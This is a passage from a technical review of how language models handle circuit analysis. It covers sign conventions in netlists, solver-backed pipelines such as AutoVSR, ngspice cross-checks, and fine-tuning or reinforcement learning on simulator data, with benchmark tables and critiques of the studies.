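| Node q | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Source V1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Source V2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The 1.25 in the row for node A is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/2, one term for each resistor connected to the node. The source rows give v_p = 10 V and v_q = 20 V, so only node A's voltage is unknown. Its row becomes 1.25v = 15, so v = 12 V. The rows for p and q then give i_V1 = 1 A and i_V2 = −4 A.

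The same stamps work with letters in place of numbers, and then the result is a formula:

v_A = (V1/R1 + V2/R3)/(1/R1 + 1/R2 + 1/R3).

Capacitors and inductors enter the table the same way, through their impedances, so the same procedure also gives transfer functions. The procedure applies only to linear circuits. Lcapy's *Circuit analysis* excludes diodes and transistors except where a linear approximation holds, such as for small signals.

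### Which signs the model still chooses

With this method, the software sets every sign in Kirchhoff's sums, so the model no longer has to determine whether a shared branch carries a sum or a difference. The model also can't drop a minus sign while eliminating unknowns.

The order of a resistor's nodes in the netlist doesn't affect the node voltages. *Automated Netlist Generation for 3D Electrothermal and Electromagnetic Field Problems* (2018) describes a circuit as a set of directed branches and records their directions in a matrix of −1, 0 and 1. A resistor's direction enters the calculation twice, once in the voltage across it and once in the current it adds to each node's sum, so reversing it produces two minus signs that cancel. Swapping a voltage source's nodes produces only one minus sign, because the source's voltage is fixed in advance, so the netlist then describes a different circuit.

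Dependent sources offer more chances for a mistake, because some have four nodes. Consider the small-signal model of a simple transistor amplifier, in which a source draws a current g_m·v_in out of the output node, where a load resistor R is connected:

```
G1 out 0 in 0 gm
RL out 0 R
```

The gain is −g_m·R, or −10 for g_m = 5 mA/V and R = 2 kΩ. Swapping either the first two nodes of G1 or the last two changes it to +10, and swapping both pairs restores −10. If a current controls the source instead of a voltage, the sign also depends on the direction of that current. The Lcapy documentation defines this direction as from the positive node of the controlling component to the negative node.

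The model also has to convert the results to the current directions defined in the problem. The symbolic circuit program Analog Insydes, like SPICE, counts a voltage source's current from plus to minus, according to Wolfram's manual page *VoltageSource*. By that rule, the source currents in the two-mesh circuit are 1 A and −4 A, while the clockwise mesh currents are −1 A and −4 A. The model must therefore reverse the first sign and keep the second. If it copies both, it makes a convention error despite correct algebra. In SPARC, the largest group of remaining failures came from misreading correct simulator output, and included polarity mistakes.

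### AutoVSR: from a drawing to a formula

AutoVSR, which Xiao and colleagues published in July 2026, turns a drawing into a formula. A vision-language model first classifies the drawing as a circuit or a block diagram and lists the kinds of component in it. It then receives the syntax rules for only those components and writes a description that the software can execute. This description is a netlist in Lcapy's format for a circuit, or a list of blocks, connections and signs for a block diagram.

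The description has to pass four checks in order:

1. The text follows the format, component by component.
2. A netlist has a ground and an independent source, and a block diagram names its input and output.
3. The software can build the circuit without finding shorted sources or floating nodes, and its equations have a unique solution. In a block diagram, a path must lead from input to output.
4. The software can derive a target expression, such as a transfer function.

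If a check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to three attempts in total. Once the description passes, the model plans the calculation and calls tools from a library of 28. Nineteen use Lcapy to find quantities such as voltages, impedances and gains, and the other nine apply Mason's formula to block diagrams. The model can take at most 20 steps, and its last instruction is to copy the tool's result without deriving or simplifying anything.

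Xiao and colleagues tested AutoVSR on the generated problems from CircuitSense, with corrected labels. The table shows the percentage of transfer functions that Gemini 3 Flash got right and the average percentage across seven models.

| Type of circuit | Gemini alone | Gemini with AutoVSR | Average alone | Average with AutoVSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistors only | 37.95 | 84.94 | 14.89 | 81.32 |
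| Resistors, inductors, capacitors | 35.67 | 89.18 | 15.29 | 79.78 |
| Small-signal, with dependent sources | 23.06 | 74.35 | 10.68 | 40.12 |
| Modules such as op-amps | 11.93 | 84.66 | 11.77 | 54.63 |
| Block diagrams | 3.95 | 87.72 | 11.84 | 41.73 |
| All | 23.40 | 82.85 | 12.70 | 57.07 |

On transient responses, Gemini rose from 2.85% to 85.84%, and GLM-4.6V-Flash, a much weaker model, from 0.69% to 63.25%.

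Small-signal circuits gained least on average, at 29.4 points, just behind block diagrams at 29.9. Gemini's very large gain raised the block-diagram average, but five of the other six models gained least on block diagrams. Gemini gained least on resistor networks, where its starting score was highest. With AutoVSR, Gemini still scored lowest on small-signal circuits. Xiao and colleagues point out that dependent sources are very sensitive to which terminal is which, as the amplifier example shows.

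### What produced the gain

To see which parts matter, Xiao and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the transfer-function test.

| Part removed | Gemini 3 Flash | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.85% | 49.85% |
| Tool library | 20.49% | 4.21% |
| Four checks | 74.97% | 31.31% |
| Syntax rules for components | 70.73% | 29.85% |
| Planning step | 74.20% | 35.71% |

Without the tools, both models scored slightly lower than they had with no help, so writing a netlist did not help them when they still had to do the derivation themselves. The checks mattered less, and they helped GLM more than Gemini, probably because GLM wrote more faulty netlists.

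Part of the gain on transient responses may come from notation. AutoVSR's syntax rules include the step source that the reference answers assume but the questions don't mention, and Lcapy then supplies the disputed factor of 1/s. The op-amp rule follows the benchmark even more closely, matching a line in one of the netlists that Akbari and colleagues print, down to the arbitrary node number 31. The models working alone did not have these rules.

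The scores fit this explanation. Judging by the percentages, all the small-signal circuits and block diagrams were transfer-function problems, leaving only three circuit types with transient problems. On those three, Gemini alone solved about 30% of the transfer-function problems but under 3% of the transient problems. With AutoVSR, it solved about 87% and 86%. Since the circuits were of the same kinds, Gemini's gap must come from lacking something that AutoVSR supplies, and the missing convention is a likely candidate.

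### Was the comparison fair?

The minimal reasoning and the 4,096-token limit hurt the models working alone more than AutoVSR, because those models had to read the drawing and finish the derivation in one response, while AutoVSR spread the work over several. AutoVSR's gain on transfer functions is 42 points instead of 59 when compared with the 40.89% that Gemini 3 Flash reached with the step-by-step prompt.

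A smaller test included stronger models, all from 2025:

| System | Correct | Tokens per problem | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with AutoVSR | 89.3% | 4,563 | 17 s |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus with AutoVSR | 74.8% | 5,487 | 36 s |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash with AutoVSR | 56.3% | 8,490 | 51 s |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 52.4% | 13,412 | 118 s |
| GPT-5 alone | 45.6% | 7,152 | 148 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 26.2% | 7,033 | 90 s |

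Xiao and colleagues describe the test as 100 cases, but the percentages fit 103 cases. They conclude that AutoVSR lets GLM outperform much larger models. But GLM with AutoVSR leads Gemini 3 Pro by only four problems and GPT-5 by eleven, and either lead could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash with AutoVSR leads Gemini 3 Pro by 38 problems, which is far too many to be due to chance.

The token counts for the stronger models are well above 4,096. Either the limit didn't apply to them or the counts include the input, and the paper doesn't specify which. It also doesn't mention a code tool for any of the three. The test therefore compares models that had a solver with models that apparently had none. A strong model with Lcapy, the same syntax rules and three attempts might match or beat AutoVSR, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

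### The same model with and without SageMath

Snopov and Magai's July 2026 study of SageMath isolates the effect of a tool better, though its problems come from research mathematics. Each model had two runs, which differed only in access to the tool and the instructions that went with it. With the tool, a model could write code, read the output and decide what to try next. Each piece of code ran in a fresh session for at most 45 seconds.

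The gains averaged 9.7 points but varied widely. Qwen 3.7-Max rose from 42.1% to 69.9%, while Kimi K2.7 gained 1.5 points, or two problems, after 1,421 calls to SageMath. GPT-5.5 solved ten more problems. Open-weight models gained 15.3 points on average and closed models 6.5, partly because the open-weight models started lower.

Qwen improved most on problems whose answer was a formula instead of a number, where its score rose from 27% to 63%. GPT-5.5 was already strong on these problems and gained at most five points. This difference is what one would expect if the solver mainly makes up for weak algebra.

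The strongest models typically needed only three or four rounds, and Snopov and Magai infer that these models used SageMath mainly to check answers they had already worked out. Several weaker models used all 15 calls on most problems. After a failed call, the chance that the next one succeeded ranged from 16% for Claude Sonnet 5 to as much as 77% for the best models. Many calls failed for non-mathematical reasons, such as using a variable that no longer existed in the new session.

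Tool access didn't help on every problem, and four were solved only by models without it. Snopov and Magai also caution that the gains can't be credited to computer algebra alone, because the tool came with access to documentation and repeated attempts.

AutoVSR's much larger gain doesn't mean that its solver is better, because the tasks differ. Once a linear circuit has a correct netlist, the rest of the work is mechanical, and the software can do nearly all of it. A research problem seldom reduces to one command, so the model still has to find the method.

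### A correct solution of the wrong circuit

If a model reverses the 20 V source when it writes the two-mesh netlist, the solver returns −4 V for node A instead of 12 V. The netlist still passes all four of AutoVSR's checks, which show that it describes a solvable circuit but not that it matches the drawing.

A language model's bad proposal does less harm in some kinds of mathematics than in circuit analysis, where a wrong netlist produces an answer that looks like any other. In *O-Forge* (Khaitan and Ganesh, 2025), a language model suggests how to split an inequality into easier cases, and the algebra program Mathematica then tries to prove each case. For example, the proof that some constant C satisfies xy ≤ C(x log x + e^y) for all x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0 is short if the cases y ≤ 2 log x and y > 2 log x are treated separately. If the model suggests a useless split, Mathematica fails to find a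 proof, and the user learns that something went wrong.

AutoVSR's results suggest that translation is now the main source of error. All seven models used the same solver, yet their scores on transfer functions ranged from 39% for Llama 4 to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of that spread must come from the descriptions and tool calls the models wrote. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many netlists matched their drawings, so we can't tell how much of the spread comes from misread circuits.

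The repair step can even turn an obvious error into a hidden one. Suppose the model gives the lower end of the amplifier's output circuit its own name, e, instead of connecting it to ground:

```
G1 out e in 0 gm
RL out e R
```

The output circuit now floats, and the third check fails. AutoVSR tells the model to compare the netlist with the drawing, but it also suggests adding a resistor from a floating node to ground. If the model adds one at the output node, the equations become solvable. The new resistor is the only link between the output circuit and ground, so no current can flow through it. The output voltage therefore comes out as zero, which gives a gain of zero instead of the correct −10. The final instructions tell the model to accept a zero if the tool returns one.

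The solver can also be wrong. AutoVSR's version of Mason's formula includes the products of the gains of two non-touching loops but omits those of three or more. For three unity feedback loops in series, each around a block with a gain of 10, the correct overall gain is (10/11)³, or about 0.75, but the shortened formula gives 1,000/331, or about 3.02. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many of the benchmark's diagrams have three non-touching loops.

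## Which errors does a circuit simulator catch?

AutoVSR takes its answer from the solver, so it has no second answer that could reveal an error in the netlist. A simulator can also be used to check the model's own answer. The model solves the problem itself, ngspice solves it from a netlist, and a program compares the results. The results will disagree if the model drops a sign in its algebra. But if the model misreads the drawing and uses that reading for both solutions, the results can agree even though both are wrong.

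Chen, Sun and Zhang built a system of this kind around Gemini 2.5 Pro and described it in *Enhancing Large Language Models for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving*. They published the paper in December 2025 and have since revised it.

### What Gemini got wrong on its own

The main test has 83 problems from an undergraduate circuits course at Georgia Tech, all adapted from one textbook. Gemini solved 66 of them (79.52%) when given only the text and the diagram. The researchers sorted the 17 failures by cause, and one failure had two causes.

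| Cause | Problems |
|---|---|
| Misread polarity of a source | 6 |
| Wrong direction for a current | 5 |
| Misread connections | 2 |
| Mistake in the circuit analysis | 5 |

In 11 of the 17 failures, Gemini reversed a plus mark or an arrow. Not all of these are convention errors, because reversing a source changes the circuit itself.

Chen and colleagues also clarified four problem statements by hand. In three op-amp problems, the diagram labels a current i_o and a voltage v_o on different components, and Gemini almost always assigned both to the same component. The sentence added to each problem specifies the path of i_o, for example from the op-amp's input through a resistor to its output. In the fourth problem, the added text describes how a switch moves.

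### A second solution from ngspice

In the pipeline's first step, Gemini describes the diagram in words. One prompt is for tracing every labelled current: the direction of its arrow, the node it leaves, the component it passes through and the node it reaches.

Image software then crops each source out of the diagram. A neural network called YOLO finds the round symbols of independent sources, and a rule-based script looks for the diamond shapes of dependent ones. Gemini reads the polarity again from each cropped image, and this reading replaces the first. Chen and colleagues had found that Gemini reads polarity reliably when an image contains only the source.

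Gemini then solves the problem step by step. In a separate set of prompts, it writes a file for ngspice and checks the file against the description. A script compares the two results point by point over time or frequency. If they differ, it compares only the last 5% of the points, because a simulated circuit may need time to settle into the steady state that a textbook answer describes.

When the answers still disagree, Gemini solves the problem again with slightly more randomness and also writes a new ngspice file. If that doesn't help, a person corrects the description of the circuit. As a last resort, a person comments on Gemini's solution and Gemini tries once more.

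Only 66 of the 83 problems suit this check. The others are excluded for reasons such as having no diagram or asking for a formula without giving component values. A few of the 66 ask for the component value that produces a given voltage. For those, the pipeline puts Gemini's value into the netlist and checks whether ngspice returns that voltage.

### How much each stage added

| Stage | Solved | Share of 83 | Person involved |
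|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 66 | 79.52% | no |
| Cropped sources and current prompts | 71 | 85.54% | no |
| Automatic retries after a mismatch | 76 | 91.57% | no |
| Corrected circuit descriptions | 77 | 92.77% | yes |
| Comments on the solution | 81 | 97.59% | yes |

The study's headline figure of 97.59% therefore includes human help. The best result without a person in the loop is 91.57%, which also relies on the four clarified problem statements.

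The cropped pictures eliminated failures caused by misread source polarities. The prompts about currents were less successful. Wrong current directions accounted for 9 of the 12 remaining failures, up from 5 of 17, and four of the five problems that had failed for this reason failed for it again. Stating the direction did not prevent the error in one of those four, an op-amp problem with a hand-written sentence about the current's path.

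The net gain of five problems at this stage is also uncertain. The pipeline solved ten problems that Gemini alone had failed but failed five that Gemini alone had solved, a split that chance could easily produce. A second table in the paper shows Gemini alone solving 46 of the 66 problems suitable for simulation, but the list of 17 failures implies 51. That discrepancy is as large as the whole gain from this stage.

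Gemini's first answers in the pipeline were wrong on 12 of the 66 problems, and the circuit simulator, ngspice, gave a different result for 11 of those. It also gave a different result for two correct answers because its netlists were faulty. Simply running Gemini again fixed five of the 11 errors. After these retries, Gemini's answer matched the simulator's on 60 problems, and 59 of those answers were right.

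ngspice caught many wrong current directions even though its solution and Gemini's started from the same description. Reviewers judged 64 of the 66 descriptions accurate, so Gemini probably reversed most of those currents later, while solving the equations, and ngspice doesn't repeat that step.

### When both solutions share the mistake

The simulation did not catch the twelfth wrong answer because Gemini had misread the diagram. Gemini solved the wrong circuit and wrote a netlist for that same circuit, so the ngspice result matched its answer. Nobody reviewed the circuit description, because a person checked only the problems where the two answers differed.

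Harder diagrams make this more common. Chen and colleagues redrew the 66 problems by hand in four styles and added 43 problems from a second textbook, whose current arrows are inside the wires instead of beside them.

| Diagrams | Gemini alone | Pipeline, first answer | Final, with human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, first textbook | 46 of 66 | 54 | 64 |
| Hand-drawn, white paper | 47 of 66 | 50 | 60 |
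| Hand-drawn, lined paper | 41 of 66 | 50 | 59 |
| Hand-drawn, digital notebook | 40 of 66 | 52 | 60 |
| Hand-drawn, IEC symbols | 45 of 66 | 51 | 61 |
| Printed, second textbook | 25 of 43 | 27 | 36 |

On the second textbook, the score rose from 58.14% to 83.72%, but the improvement before any retries or human help was only two problems. Gemini described 31 of the 43 diagrams correctly. The simulator was also less effective here. Sixteen of Gemini's first answers were wrong, but only 11 problems went on to a second attempt, so the simulator check caught at most 11 of the 16 errors. All seven answers that were still wrong at the end came from misreadings that had passed the ngspice check.

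Across the six sets of diagrams, 33 answers were still wrong at the end, 19 from this cause. In another six, Gemini had described the circuit correctly but misinterpreted it while solving. In one published example, it recognises a mesh current as counterclockwise and then gets its direction wrong in one branch. Five more were reasoning errors, two came from misread graphs and one was an arithmetic mistake.

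If the model's calculation and its netlist share a misreading of the diagram, catching the error requires going back to the drawing. Chen and colleagues suggest having software redraw the circuit from the netlist so that a person can compare it with the original. It might also help to have the model read the diagram again when it writes the netlist, provided it doesn't make the same mistake twice.

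The checks also make the pipeline slower and more expensive. It averaged about five and a half minutes and 46 cents per problem across the first textbook's printed and hand-drawn diagrams, compared with a minute and a half and 12 cents for Gemini alone. These figures exclude the human work.

### Three equations with complex numbers

One other printed problem from the first textbook was still wrong at the end. It asks for three mesh currents in an alternating-current circuit, and the correct equations are

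(65 − j35)I₁ + (−25 + j50)I₃ = 48∠75°

(32 − j34)I₂ + j50·I₃ = −48∠75°

(−25 + j50)I₁ + j50·I₂ + (25 − j60)I₃ = 0,

where 48∠75° is a phasor with a size of 48 and an angle of 75°. The pipeline never solved it, even after a person had commented on the solution. It isn't among the 17 problems that Gemini failed on its own, so the model had apparently got it right once before.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the mathematical reasoning of language models needs to improve. That may be so, but this problem doesn't depend on it. The first equation gives I₁ in terms of I₃, and the second gives I₂ in terms of I₃. Substituting both into the third leaves one unknown. The steps are routine, but each involves multiplying and dividing complex numbers, so there are many chances to lose a sign. NumPy, a standard numerical library for Python, solves the whole system in one call:

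```
import cmath, math
import numpy as np

E = cmath.rect(48, math.radians(75))
A = [[65-35j,  0,      -25+50j],
     [0,       32-34j,  50j],
     [-25+50j, 50j,     25-60j]]
print(np.linalg.solve(A, [E, -E, 0]))
```

In phasor form, the currents are I₁ = 0.794∠111.0° A, I₂ = 0.789∠−61.7° A and I₃ = 0.229∠176.3° A. Gemini already wrote Python for the pipeline, but only to convert its finished answers into numbers for the comparison. Letting it solve the problem in Python too would probably have fixed this failure with less effort than human review.

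### A faulty circuit that runs

ngspice can also return a misleading number from a netlist that contains an obvious fault. Hedayati Pirouzan (2026), in *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, demonstrates this with a 5 V source and two equal resistors in series:

```
Correct          Faulty
V1 in 0 5        V1 in 0 5
R1 in a 1k       R1 in a 1k
R2 a 0 1k        R2 a b 1k
```

In the correct circuit, the resistors share the voltage equally and node a is at 2.50 V. In the faulty one, the far end of R2 connects to nothing, so no current flows, R1 drops no voltage and node a is at 5.00 V. ngspice returns both values without an error or a warning. The 5.00 V result is correct for the faulty netlist but not for the intended circuit.

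The ngspice manual requires every node to have at least two connections, with a few exceptions, and a DC path to ground. Node b breaks the first rule, but the equations still have a solution because the one for node b only requires the current through R2 to be zero. A node between two capacitors breaks the second rule. Capacitors carry no steady current, so that node's equation has no terms, its voltage is undetermined, and ngspice stops with an error.

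Hedayati Pirouzan then measured how often a structural check and ngspice disagree on circuits that a language model has designed. GPT-4o mini received 150 descriptions of circuits in Persian, English or Spanish and produced lists of components and connections, which ordinary code converted into netlists. The study evaluates each circuit at four levels:

| Level | Requirement | GPT-4o mini | Muse Spark 1.2 |
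|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | The list follows the required format | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Topology | There is a ground, no loose pin and no shorted source | 82.7% | 100.0% |
| Execution | ngspice runs the netlist | 88.7% | 99.3% |
| Components | The circuit contains the requested parts | 74.0% | 95.3% |

A circuit can pass one level and fail another. For GPT-4o mini, 117 circuits passed both the topology check and ngspice, and 10 failed both. Another 16 failed the topology check but ran in ngspice, and 12 of these had exactly the right parts with one terminal unconnected. The remaining 7 passed the topology check but failed in ngspice, usually because they lacked a path for direct current. The topology check misses this error because it counts a node's connections without testing where they lead.

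Fixing a circuit's topology doesn't necessarily make it run in ngspice. When a circuit failed the topology check, the model received a description of the fault and could try again. On a sample of 45 circuits, this raised the number with a valid topology from 18 to 38, but the number that ran in ngspice only from 35 to 41. In one case, the model added a resistor to a loose node and satisfied the check, but ngspice then rejected the circuit because of a shorted source.

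GPT-4o mini is an old and weak model, so its error rates are little evidence about current models. Muse Spark 1.2 produced no circuit that ran with a broken topology. However, the faulty divider example involves no language model, so ngspice would still report no error if a better model made the same mistake.

The test setup can also create false errors. Muse Spark's first execution score was 94.0%, with nine failures. Six were oscillators, for which the test program had used ngspice to compute a steady state, which oscillators don't have. Simulating them over time instead, as the working system already did, removed these false failures.

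None of the four levels tests polarity, so a netlist with a reversed source can pass them all, as it can pass AutoVSR's checks. Hedayati Pirouzan also points out that having the right components doesn't show that a circuit works.

### Reading the simulator's signs

Even when the netlist is right, a checker must account for SPICE's sign convention, in which current flowing from plus to minus through a source is positive. A source that supplies power therefore has a negative current. CircuitBread's *Example Circuits and Netlists* includes a resistor network in which a 24 V and a 15 V source both supply power, and SPICE prints their currents as −1.425 mA and −0.6485 mA.

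In the two-mesh example, the left source's current has the opposite sign to i1, while the right source's current agrees with i2.

| Quantity | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct i1 and i2 | −1 A | −4 A |
| Source currents from ngspice | +1 A | −4 A |
| Source currents with both signs reversed | −1 A | +4 A |

A checker that compares the source currents directly with the model's answer would reject the correct i1 and, worse, approve +1 A, which has the wrong sign. Reversing every source current, on the grounds that SPICE "prints supplies as negative", moves the problem to the right mesh, where the checker would approve +4 A, which also has the wrong sign. Comparing only magnitudes avoids rejecting correct answers over their sign but misses every answer that is wrong only in sign.

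A safer method is to measure the current in the direction that the problem declares. The manual of Ngspice recommends using a source of zero volts as an ammeter, since it doesn't affect the circuit. In the netlist below, VM1 and VM2 are ammeters in series with R1 and R3:

```
two-mesh example with ammeters
V1 p 0 10
R1 p x 2
VM1 x A 0
R2 A 0 4
R3 A y 2
VM2 y q 0
V2 q 0 20
.op
.end
```

The plus node of each ammeter comes first on its line, so current is positive from p towards A in VM1 and from A towards q in VM2. Their readings are −1 A and −4 A, the same as i1 and i2. If the model lists an ammeter's nodes in the wrong order, the sign error returns.

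The Georgia Tech pipeline also uses such ammeters, and the signs need careful attention. Chen and colleagues' prompts to Gemini state several times that the current ngspice reports for a source has the opposite sign to the current the source supplies. They also instruct the model to check the direction of every measured current against the problem statement.

Units can go wrong in a similar way. ngspice ignores case in its suffixes, so M and m both mean a thousandth, and only MEG means a million. The manual has a threshold of five millivolts as 5mV in one example and 5MV in another. The suffix F stands for femto, or 10⁻¹⁵, so a capacitor with the value 1F is one femtofarad instead of one farad.

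A checker that looks at only one quantity may miss a wrong unit suffix. Suppose two 1 MΩ resistors divide 5 V, and the model writes both values as 1M. ngspice reads M as milli, so each resistor becomes 0.001 Ω. The simulated current is 2,500 A instead of 2.5 µA, but the midpoint voltage is still 2.50 V.

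## Can training remove the errors?

Algebra systems and simulators work around a language model's mistakes, while fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers give the model more examples of a task and adjust its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

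Training could teach a model what notation means, for example that a diamond in a circuit diagram marks a dependent source. It could also improve how a system reads drawings. *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving* uses a fine-tuned YOLO network to find sources for this reason. Training could also teach the model to apply whatever convention the prompt declares, but ordinary examples may not teach this. If every mesh current in the training set is clockwise, a model can answer correctly by always assuming clockwise, without reading the declaration.

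### Training answers from a simulator

A program can generate circuit problems and solve them without human help. It chooses the components, picks a random direction for each current's arrow, calculates the currents and gives each one the sign that matches its arrow. For the two-mesh circuit, it would record −4 A if i2 is defined as clockwise and +4 A if counterclockwise. The results can be used as worked answers or to compute a reward.

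Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model on mechanics questions. Their program assembles random scenes from parts such as blocks and pulleys, runs them in a physics simulator and turns the results into questions. The model gets a reward if its answer is within 5% of the simulated value, so an answer with the right magnitude but the wrong sign gets no reward, provided the grader keeps the sign.

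Training on at most 6,400 questions raised the scores of five Qwen models by 4.3 to 7.5 percentage points on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. Each model solved only about three to six more problems, but all five improved. Supervised fine-tuning on 200,000 examples with solutions from stronger models lowered one model's score from 19.8% to 15.9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 25.2%.

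Some generated questions can be answered correctly with wrong reasoning. For example, when a block slides on a movable wedge, a model that treats the block and wedge as one solid body may still get the right number. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore removed parts of each scene or glued them together, simulated it again, and discarded the question if the answer stayed the same. This eliminated about 15% of the questions. Trained with this filter, the smallest model scored 13.2% on the Olympiad problems, compared with 7.1% without it.

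Training on sign conventions would need a similar filter. The power in a resistor is the same whichever way its current arrow points, so a model can answer a question about that power without reading the arrow. The program could reverse the arrow in each question and keep only the questions whose answers change sign.

### Using a stated scale

The closest test of training a model to obey a stated convention concerns lengths. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, models estimate sizes and speeds from video. A video alone can't show how large a scene is, because a toy car near the camera can look the same as a real car farther away. The prompt therefore supplies a reference, such as the diameter of a ball. If every length in the prompt is multiplied by a factor α, the new prompt still fits the video, and the right answer is multiplied by α too:

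answer(α) = α × answer(1).

The researchers gave eight models 159 questions from the QuantiPhy benchmark, with α between 0.01 and 100. They measured each model's response as a slope, which is 1 if the answer grows in proportion to the stated scale and 0 if it doesn't change with the scale. The researchers told the models in the prompt to trust the reference even when it looked unusual, but the median slopes still ranged from 0.69 for GLM-4.6V to 0.94 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

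All eight models were most accurate at the usual scale, but by very different margins. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.2 out of 100 at that scale and less than 30 at either end of the range. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B scored less than two points higher at the usual scale than at their next-best scale. The slopes were lowest on internet footage and much higher on most clips with the background removed, which suggests that recognising a familiar scene biases a model towards familiar sizes.

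Another test changed only the unit. Writing 1 cm as 10 mm describes the same ball, so the answer shouldn't change. For the two models given this test, only 13% to 30% of answers stayed the same, depending on the model and the new unit, and 40% to 58% changed by more than a factor of two. Some of these changes may be random, because the models' answers weren't fully repeatable.

The cause doesn't seem to be missing knowledge of physics. The same two models were asked by what factor a result would change in 87 cases where it shouldn't change at all, such as the flight time of a larger ball, and both got every case right. But when they had to give lengths in metres before and after a change that should have had no effect, one model's two answers differed by more than 10% in 95% of cases, and the other's did in 77%.

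A sign convention has the same structure. Reversing the arrow for i2 doesn't change the circuit, but it multiplies the right answer by −1, a factor known in advance. In both tasks, a model can know the physics and still answer as if the usual choice applied. But the scale study required measuring from video, and its scoring discarded minus signs, so it provides no direct evidence about sign errors.

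### Training without an answer key

The researchers also used the scaling rule to train a model without needing to know the true speeds. They asked it each question once at the usual scale, then trained it to multiply that answer by α when the lengths in the prompt were multiplied by α. If its first answer was 38.4 cm/s, the target for lengths five times as large was 192 cm/s.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on 338 questions about simulated videos. Training took 32 minutes on a laptop. One test used 120 questions about simulated sliding blocks, a kind of motion absent from the training videos. The other used the QuantiPhy questions, 67 of which use real footage. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model either with the simulator's exact answers or without changing the scale. The accuracy scores are averages over five scales from 0.05 to 20.

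| Training targets | Simulated: slope | Simulated: accuracy | QuantiPhy: slope | QuantiPhy: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.66 | 20.8 | 0.33 | 17.1 |
| Own answers, varied scales | 0.94 | 30.0 | 0.57 | 23.4 |
| Exact answers, varied scales | 0.92 | 34.8 | 0.69 | 23.9 |
| Own answers, usual scale only | 0.71 | 25.9 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Exact answers, usual scale only | 0.18 | 18.8 | 0.06 | 16.0 |

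Training the model on its own answers at varied scales improved its performance on both tests, although its slope on QuantiPhy was still far from 1. The gains held at scales of 0.02 and 50, which were outside the range used in training. The method has been tried only on this small model, so larger models may respond differently.

The last row matters most for circuits. The model trained only on exact answers at the usual scale almost stopped using the stated scale, but its accuracy at the usual scale on the simulated videos rose from 27.7 to 37.1, the highest of any version. Anyone who tested only at that scale would have picked this model, even though it had learned to ignore the instruction. Training a model on thousands of correct solutions with clockwise currents could similarly reduce its use of declared current directions.

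Training on a model's own answers is less attractive for signs because it makes the answers consistent without making them right. A model that wrongly gives +4 A for a clockwise i2 would learn to give −4 A for a counterclockwise one, which is also wrong. It is better to train on correct answers from a circuit solver, which are easy to generate, and to vary the reference directions.

### Diagram readers and textbooks

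In *MAPS*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained CogVLM-17B, an open vision-language model, to turn circuit diagrams into netlists. A program generated 20,000 random circuits of resistors and sources, each with a drawing and a matching netlist, and the model learned from 16,000 of these pairs. The program chose each component's direction at random, with both directions equally likely, so the model couldn't do well by assuming that every plus terminal is at the top. In the full system, the trained model writes a netlist, ngspice simulates it, and a general-purpose model uses the results to answer the question.

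On 79 textbook problems about resistive circuits, the system raised GPT-4V's score from 7.6% to 32.9%. GPT-4V is long out of date, and the gain combines the effects of the trained reader and the simulator. In a sample of 20 problems, the system solved 55% with the simulation results and 15% without them.

Reading the diagram remained the main difficulty. Of 20 errors that Zhu and colleagues examined, 18 arose while converting the diagram into a netlist. Among diagrams with printed component values, the netlists gave the right simulation results for 85% of synthetic diagrams but only 53% of a small sample from textbooks. A reversed source would normally make a netlist fail this check, but so would a missing wire, and the study has no separate score for directions.

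Training on text aims to improve a model's knowledge of circuits. In *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to turn 20 textbooks into questions with worked solutions, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Its score on 1,181 multiple-choice questions about analog circuits rose from 68.9% to 84.6%. The newer Qwen3-32B scored 80.9% without this training, so switching to it would have produced about three quarters of the gain. The benchmark doesn't separately score whether a model keeps signs correct, and one of its questions, about the advantages of a type of high-speed circuit, requires no calculation.

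### Rewards from circuit simulation

Reinforcement learning with circuit simulators has produced larger improvements, but in circuit design rather than circuit analysis. The model proposes a design, and the simulator tests whether it meets targets such as gain and power consumption.

In *SLIC*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to adjust an amplifier's component values over up to eight rounds, giving it ngspice simulation results after each round. They first trained it on useful steps from a larger model, then used reinforcement learning. A design succeeded if it met all four performance targets to within 5%.

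| Model | 35 amplifier circuits used in training | 6 held-out amplifier circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 26.5% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 87.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, without this training | 90.6% | 86.2% |

The trained model is small enough to run on a company's own computers. It nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on familiar amplifiers but was 16 points behind on new ones. A circuit that doesn't amplify at all may use very little power, so Xu and colleagues designed the reward to give such circuits no credit for saving power.

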